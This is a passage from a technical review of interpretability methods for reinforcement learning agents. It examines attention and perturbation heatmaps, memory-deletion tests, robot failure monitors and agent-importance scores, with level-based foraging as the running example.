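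The profile doesn't divide an object's total by its size, so a large block of bricks tends to get a higher percentage than a small ball. Within one agent, the 60% therefore doesn't mean "three times as important as something with 20%". Comparing the same object across agents that see the same inputs avoids this problem, and Beylier and colleagues mostly use the profile this way.

In another experiment, they built versions of Pong with a second ball, which earned nothing in one version and a reward for each rebound in another. They gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the two balls. Agents most often played the ball with the larger share of the weight, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preference. Agents for which the second ball was worthless still gave it some weight and sometimes played it. A foraging researcher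 could copy this experiment almost directly by putting two items of different levels at equal distances on opposite sides of an agent and checking whether it goes to the one with the larger share of the weight.

Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *OGAM*, use shares to monitor robots while they work. The robots' policies receive camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". The share of object o is

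s_o = Σ_p a_p c_po,

where a_p is the attention on image patch p, weighted by its influence on the predicted action, and c_po is the fraction of the patch that the object covers. A patch with 0.10 of the attention that is half covered by the bowl adds 0.05 to the bowl's share. In a grid world, c_po is simply 1 for the object's cell and 0 elsewhere.

Darwish and colleagues then group the objects by their role in the task, which makes different tasks comparable. The roles are the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competitor among the others, the remaining objects, and the robot's gripper. In a foraging task, the roles could be food the agent can load alone, food that needs a partner, the nearest teammate, and the other teammates.

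Their monitor compares how these shares change during a run with how they changed in a successful one, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot when the two stay too far apart for three seconds. Across four policies in simulation, it stopped 87% to 100% of failing runs and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful ones. The median stop came after 5 to 12 seconds of a 20-second run.

Attention helped the monitor catch failures for some policies, but much of the warning was already visible in the robot's actions. A version that compared those actions and used no attention caught 72% to 100% of failures. It did worse than the full monitor on two policies, equally well on one and better on another. The share of attention on the named objects, which is the closest equivalent to "it looks at the food", caught only 40% to 82% of failures when used alone.

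In most of the failures that the monitor didn't catch, the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it. In a separate test with 87 unfamiliar instructions, one policy approached the most relevant named object in 23 runs. The median early share of attention on that object was 0.26 in those runs and 0.06 in the others, but the robot carried out none of the 87 instructions. A high share can help predict which object an agent will approach, but it doesn't show that the agent knows what to do there.

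### Do the maps help people predict an agent?

People often feel that they understand an agent better after seeing a heatmap, and several studies have tested whether they do. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) showed 40 participants clips of a Ms. Pac-Man agent, followed by either object-deletion maps or ordinary screenshots of the last frames, and asked them to predict its next move. The group that saw maps was right 58.0% of the time and the group that saw screenshots was right 56.5% of the time, which isn't a significant difference. The map group did as well despite having less information about walls and the identity of objects, since the maps replaced the screenshots.

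The average conceals large differences between scenes. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards some pellets. Maps seem most useful when the agent pursues something other than what a human player would. In another scene, the screenshot group did better.

Anderson and colleagues asked 124 people without AI training to predict which of four targets an agent would attack at 14 points in a game. Some saw heatmaps, some saw bars showing the reward the agent expected from each action, some saw both and some saw neither. No kind of explanation was best throughout. At three of the points, the group with both did worst and the group with neither did best, apparently because people with both tried to take everything into account. Participants were later scored on their descriptions of how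 the agent made decisions. Those who had seen heatmaps scored somewhat higher than those who hadn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The difference for the reward bars was significant (p = 0.012).

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed 133 participants short videos of Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. Adding heatmaps to the videos made no significant difference to how well people named the objects that mattered to an agent or picked the better of two agents. Choosing important and varied scenes instead of random ones helped more. One participant didn't know whether to prefer an agent that looked around the board or one that concentrated on a small area, and a heatmap doesn't show which is better.

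Maps have most clearly helped people identify which part of the screen an agent relies on, which is a narrower question than how it will move. Greydanus and colleagues asked people what their Breakout agents mainly used to make decisions, including the agent trained to rely on hint pixels at the top of the screen. From ordinary video, 67.7% said this agent used the ball, but with maps, 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels. People only had to name a region, which the map shows directly. To predict a move, they would also need to know whether an object attracts or repels the agent and what the agent does when two objects pull it in different directions.

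Altered scenes can supply some of that information. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, train a network to change a game image as little as possible while making the agent choose a different action. In one example, Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest path to a pill. In the altered image, a ghost has disappeared and Pac-Man takes that path, which suggests that the agent was avoiding the ghost and hadn't overlooked the route. In their user study, such images helped people work out the agents' strategies, but not choose the right agent for a given task.

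A small grid allows few enough one-object changes to test them all, without a trained image generator. In the example view, trying every way to add a food item or teammate of a given level takes 44 runs of the policy, trying every way to move an object takes another 44, and removing each object in turn takes two. These 90 runs find every such change that alters the agent's move. Printing two or three of those changed views beside the heatmap, with the agent's new move in each, would let readers check whether the agent follows the food.

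## How memory and teammates limit a single agent's map

Testing every one-object change to an agent's view can't reveal reasons that lie outside that view, such as food the agent saw earlier or a habit it has formed with a teammate. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (2026) notes a similar limitation of feature-importance methods, which usually explain single steps and capture long-term patterns poorly.

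### Food that the agent remembers

Suppose a recurrent agent M sees two food items in its 5×5 view, a level-2 item two cells up and a level-1 item two cells down. It steps down and loads the lower item. Its view is now empty because the upper item is three cells away and M can see only two cells in each direction. M then moves up, towards food it last saw two steps ago.

For simplicity, let M's hidden state be a single number, the level of the last food item M saw above itself. M's value for moving up is half that number, and its values for all other actions are 0 when the view is empty. With a remembered level of 2, Q(up) is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as agent F's value with the food in sight.

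No map of the current view can show where this value comes from. Replacing cells with empty floor changes nothing, so a perturbation map is black and the smallest mask that preserves the action keeps no cells. An attention map would probably still have bright cells, but they would be on empty floor.

An agent that moves up whenever it sees nothing would produce the same black perturbation map. Deleting the food from the earlier view distinguishes it from M:

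1. Take the recorded view from two steps ago and replace the upper food item with empty floor.
2. Restore the hidden state that the agent had just before that view.
3. Run the network on the edited view and then on the two later views, keeping the actions that the agent actually took.
4. Compare the final action values with the originals.

If M had seen no other food above it before, its stored number drops from 2 to 0 and Q(up) drops from 1 to 0. The deleted food scores 0.5, as it did for F. The agent that always moves up in an empty view scores 0.

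Keeping the recorded actions matters because M might have moved differently without the upper item, and the later views would then differ for reasons unrelated to memory. The edit is consistent with the rest of the recording, since the upper item was out of sight in both later views. If the item had been visible for several steps, it would have to be deleted from all of them, because M might remember it from a single sighting.

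Repeating the procedure for other cells and steps gives one map for each past view. The score of cell j in the view k steps ago is

S_jk = ½ Σ_a [Q(a) − Q_jk(a)]²,

where Q(a) is the present value of action a and Q_jk(a) is its value after the deletion. At the end of a 50-step episode there are 50 × 25 = 1,250 such scores. With empty floor as the replacement, only the occupied cells need a run.

### Irrelevant memories

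A high score for remembered food isn't yet good evidence that the food itself matters, because trained agents can be sensitive to almost anything in their past. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built ten games, each with fully visible and partly hidden versions. In the fully visible versions, the current screen shows everything an agent needs to choose well, so earlier screens shouldn't influence its action values.

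Wang and colleagues trained agents with seven kinds of memory and measured the gradient of the final action values with respect to each earlier screen. In every fully visible game, screens from the first two-thirds of the episode had a significant share of the total gradient. They call this "value smearing". Gradient shares always add up to 1, so on their own they don't show that the influence is large. But adding noise to a single past screen also changed the agents' later action values, and sometimes their preferred action.

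Testing for remembered food therefore needs a control deletion. Suppose a teammate had also stood in the top row of M's earlier view and dropped out of sight along with the food. Deleting the teammate from that view should change a food-seeking agent's values much less than deleting the food. If both deletions have the same effect, the agent may be reacting to any change in its history. The scores would still be faithful, since the agent depends on both objects, but "it remembers the food" would be a poor description.

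Changing the hidden state directly is quicker but less informative. Greydanus and colleagues shrank their agents' memory vectors by 1% and measured the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, although they acknowledge that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Shrinking M's stored number by 1% would lower Q(up) from 1 to 0.99. This would show that M uses its memory, but not that the memory is about food.

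A learned mask can also cover past views. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a separate network to highlight the parts of an observation sequence that account for the agent's decisions. Like masks for single views, such a mask may leave out redundant information, such as a second sighting of the same food when the first is enough to account for the decision.

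### How often history influences the action

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, measured how much agents rely on their history in 37 cooperative scenarios, none of them foraging. One of their measures is

I(h; a | o) / H(a | o),

where o is the current view, a the action and h the agent's history, which for a recurrent agent is its hidden state. The denominator is the uncertainty about the action that remains when one knows the view, and the numerator is the part of it that the history removes. If M goes up in half of all empty views and left in the other half, always following the food it remembers, the view leaves one bit of uncertainty and the hidden state removes all of it, so the measure is 1. For F, which has no memory, it is 0.

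The measure was above its baseline in all 37 scenarios, but agents with memory earned significantly more reward than agents without it in only 16. So history often influences actions without improving them, and a map of the current view can be incomplete even when an agent without memory would do just as well. However, the baseline was easy to exceed because it was only the average result on shuffled actions. The measure is also a statistical association, so deletions are still needed to find out what the agent remembers.

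Sometimes neither the view nor the memory explains much of what an agent does. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) argues that agents trained together can learn simple conventions that bypass both, and shows in a case study that these conventions fail with partners that don't adapt. Two foragers might learn that one always searches the left half of the board and the other the right. Maps of the present and past views could then correctly be nearly black at most steps, and pairing the agent with a different partner would be a better test.

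### Seven objects out of sight

Some networks receive information from beyond the agent's view at the same time step. Motokawa and Sugawara designed DA6-X (2023) so that a local attention map would show the influence of such information. It extends DA3-X, in which a trained saliency vector collects information from the cells. In DA6-X, a separate module first processes the agent's position on the board and, in some experiments, the positions of all objects. The module writes the result into the saliency vector, which determines the attention over the agent's 7×7 view. The same view can therefore produce different heatmaps in different parts of the board.

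DA6-X was tested in an object collection game with eight agents on a 25×25 board, where each agent could earn rewards only for certain objects in certain regions. When each agent also received its own position and those of all objects as input, a DA6-X team collected 464 objects per episode and a DA3-X team collected 446. DA3-X passes this extra information straight to the action head, so its agents can change their moves in response to distant objects without any change in their heatmaps.

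In one test, an agent saw two objects at equal distances, one on its left and one on its right. Motokawa and Sugawara then added seven objects on the right, outside the view:

| Network and scene | Weight on left object | Weight on right object | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA6-X, no hidden objects | 0.169 | 0.130 | left |
| DA6-X, seven hidden objects on the right | 0.172 | 0.179 | right |
| DA3-X, no hidden objects | 0.177 | 0.169 | not reported |

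They read the higher weight on the right object as a sign that the agent knows roughly where the hidden objects are. But the weights, 0.179 and 0.172, differ by only 0.007, and DA3-X has a difference of 0.008 between the same two objects with nothing beyond the view to explain it. A gap this small could come from the trained position vectors or from chance in training.

The change between the two DA6-X scenes is better evidence. When the hidden objects appeared, the right object's weight rose by 0.049, while the left object's rose by only 0.003. One could test whether the hidden objects reliably cause such a shift by moving them to the left to see whether it reverses, or by adding them one at a time to see whether it grows. The experiment trained six agents of this type, two in each of three runs. The probability that all six would shift towards the hidden objects by chance is 1/64, assuming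 the agents are independent and shifts in either direction are equally likely. Motokawa and Sugawara acknowledge that they haven't evaluated the maps quantitatively.

Even if the heatmap shifts reliably, the shift might not cause the change in the agent's move. The saliency vector gives some attention weight to itself, so information about the hidden objects can reach the action head without passing through any cell. One could test this by fixing the cells' weights at their values from the first scene and running the rest of the network with the new saliency vector. If the agent still moves right, the change in the heatmap wasn't necessary for the decision.

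### What a bright teammate means

The same experiments show that a teammate's bright cell is hard to interpret, because the agent responded differently at almost equal weights. When a teammate stood near the closer of two objects in the upper right region, its cell had a weight of 0.128, and the agent yielded that object and turned towards the farther one. In the test with seven hidden objects, a nearby teammate's cell had a weight of 0.124, and the agent moved to the right along with the teammate.

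In the lower left region, where the teammate couldn't earn anything by collecting the object, the agent went for the closer object and the teammate's weight was 0.106. Motokawa and Sugawara conclude that the agent had learned that coordinating with this teammate wasn't worthwhile. That fits the behaviour, but 0.106 is about five times the even share of 1/50, so a reader with only the heatmap would be unlikely to guess that the agent was ignoring this teammate.

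In level-based foraging, a teammate can also be someone to wait for. Suppose a level-1 agent is directly below a level-2 item, which it can't load alone, and sees a level-1 teammate. Three agents with different rules would respond as follows:

| Rule | Teammate two cells left | Teammate two cells right | Teammate on the left side of the food | No teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids teammates | right | left | right | no preference |
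| Follows teammates | left | right | left | no preference |
| Waits for help | stay | stay | load | search elsewhere |

Deleting the teammate changes the output of all three agents, whether they avoid it, follow it or wait, so its cell is bright in all three heatmaps. Moving the teammate to the other side shows which agent avoids it and which follows it, and putting it next to the food shows which agent was waiting. If the agent is recurrent, the earlier views may need the same edits, since it may wait only if it has seen the teammate approaching.

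Records of whole episodes can help in choosing which rule to test. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) summarise an episode as a diagram showing the completed tasks, which agents completed each one, and what is known about their order. They also generate answers to questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do afterwards. One answer might be that agents 2 and 4 complete task C only after task A, and that task B "may" also be needed because its order relative to C is uncertain.

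Boggess and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of task, including level-based foraging, and found that it helped people answer questions about the agents. If the diagrams regularly show two agents loading the same items, waiting for help becomes a more plausible explanation for why a teammate is bright on the heatmap. But the answers describe regularities among features that researchers choose in advance, and one task can always come before another without being a reason for it.

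### One network, several agents

Foraging agents often share one set of network weights, as NA²Q's agents do. Researchers still need a separate map for each agent, because the agents' views and histories differ. If two teammates run M's network and both have empty views, but only one has seen food above it, only that one prefers to move up. Some implementations also add the agent's number to its input, so even agents with identical views and histories can move differently.

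When two agents share weights, we can test whether they act differently because of their memories by copying the first agent's hidden state into the second. If the second then prefers to move up, like the first, the difference was in their memories. This test makes little sense for agents with separately trained weights, because the same numbers in their hidden states may have different meanings.

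Credits from value decomposition can't replace these maps, because they describe the team value rather than an agent's reasons. An agent waiting beside a level-2 food item and a partner walking towards it could have equal credits, even if one is responding to its partner and the other to the food.

### Rewarding agents for similar maps

*Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning* (Lee and colleagues, 2021) trains agents to make their attention maps alike. Each agent has a recurrent network whose hidden state produces the attention queries, and its map is the average over its attention heads. At every step, all agents receive the extra reward

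r = −β Σ_j Σ_k JSD(A_j, A_k),

where A_j and A_k are the maps of agents j and k. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical maps and ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for maps with no bright cell in common. The factor β rises from 0 to 0.01 during early training. The agents don't share network weights, and they see the whole board, so their maps cover the same cells. With local views, only the cells where two views overlap could be compared.

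The joint attention reward helped most clearly in StagHunt, where an agent can collect berries worth one point on its own, or a stag worth five points to each agent if a partner stands next to it. Only agents with the reward learned to hunt the stag, and their maps were bright on and around it. The reward also improved performance in Meetup, where agents gather at a common landmark. In ColorGather, where agents should collect coins of the same colour, the same network performed equally well without the reward. In TaskList, which one agent can solve alone, the reward helped beginners learn faster alongside an expert.

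The extra reward makes agreement between maps much weaker evidence. Suppose F and T trained with it in a foraging game, and F put all its weight on the food while T put all its weight on a teammate. The formula counts each pair twice, so each agent would lose 2 × 0.01 × 0.693 = 0.014 per step, or 0.69 over 50 steps. That is a large loss in level-based foraging, where the whole team's food rewards add up to 1. F and T could avoid it without changing their rules if each put 0.4 on the food and 0.4 on the teammate, the same identical maps that attention weights allowed earlier.

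The StagHunt maps are more convincing because the agents' behaviour changed too. Researchers could test how much one agent relies on the stag by removing it from that agent's input while leaving it on the board and in the partner's input.

### Scoring moments and teammates instead of cells

Some methods for multi-agent systems look for important time steps or agents. In *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025), a mask network gives each agent one number per time step. If the number is at or below 0.5, a random action replaces the agent's own. Steps where a random action greatly reduces reward count as critical, and agents share information about the steps they have tested. The paper describes the method as producing saliency maps, so it is easy to confuse with methods that colour cells.

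In four games, including Pong and a driving simulation, randomising the actions at the steps that MAGIC-MASK selected reduced the reward by 15.0% to 16.2%, compared with 10.1% to 14.9% for four other methods. Maliha and Hougen at first take a larger drop to mean that a method has found more critical steps, but elsewhere they praise MAGIC-MASK for smaller drops, so it isn't clear which result is better. The mask network's main loss depends only on how close the average mask value is to 0.5. A mask of 0.5 at every step would minimise this loss without identifying any critical step, so other parts of the training have to make the mask selective.

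*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores each agent's importance at each time step. Its method, EMAI, needs only the trained agents' views and actions and the ability to run the team and observe its reward. EMAI trains one masking agent per team member to decide when to replace that member's action with a random one. Training rewards the masking agents for replacing as many actions as possible while keeping the team's reward close to the original. EMAI treats an agent as important if its masking agent rarely replaces its action.

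They tested the scores by randomising the action of the highest-scoring agent at each step and dividing the change in team reward by the change from randomising an agent chosen at random. A result of 1 means the method does no better than chance. In a StarCraft battle with 27 agents, EMAI reached 1.60, while scores based on value decomposition reached 0.94. EMAI also had the highest result in the other six tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest value decomposition does worse because it is designed to train a team, and explanation is only a by-product. This is another reason not to treat credits as measures of an agent's importance.

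When two foragers load an item together, randomising either agent's action can prevent the loading, so both get high scores. Researchers can't tell from the scores whether either agent was responding to the food, to its partner or to something it remembered, but the scores can help them choose which views to study. A team of four agents produces 200 views in a 50-step episode, and studying ten important ones closely is more useful than printing 200 heatmaps.

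### Explaining the policy that already exists

Much of this work requires a new architecture or a new training reward. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* for studying trained policies as they are. They think networks designed to be interpretable will often be too rigid for complex tasks and large teams, and may fail to capture behaviour that emerges from interaction. Their proposals include comparing what different agents perceive, identifying groups of agents with similar roles, and changing a network's internal numbers to see how its behaviour changes. Copying M's hidden state into a teammate is a small example of this last method.

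Poupart and colleagues call their research directions speculative and report no experiments. They acknowledge the known failures of saliency maps and ask for better ways to evaluate explanations. Small grid worlds with hand-written agents such as F, T and M are a good place to start developing them.

Sun and colleagues, who build concepts into their agents, object that explanations produced after training are only approximate and can be wrong. This is a fair criticism of methods that fit a simpler model to the policy. It applies less to deleting food from an earlier view, because the policy itself computes the new action values. The uncertainty there is in the choice of replacement and control. Their agents need such tests too, because they compute concepts from a hidden state. If a food concept is active while the view is empty, one has to edit earlier views to find out which sighting activated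 it.
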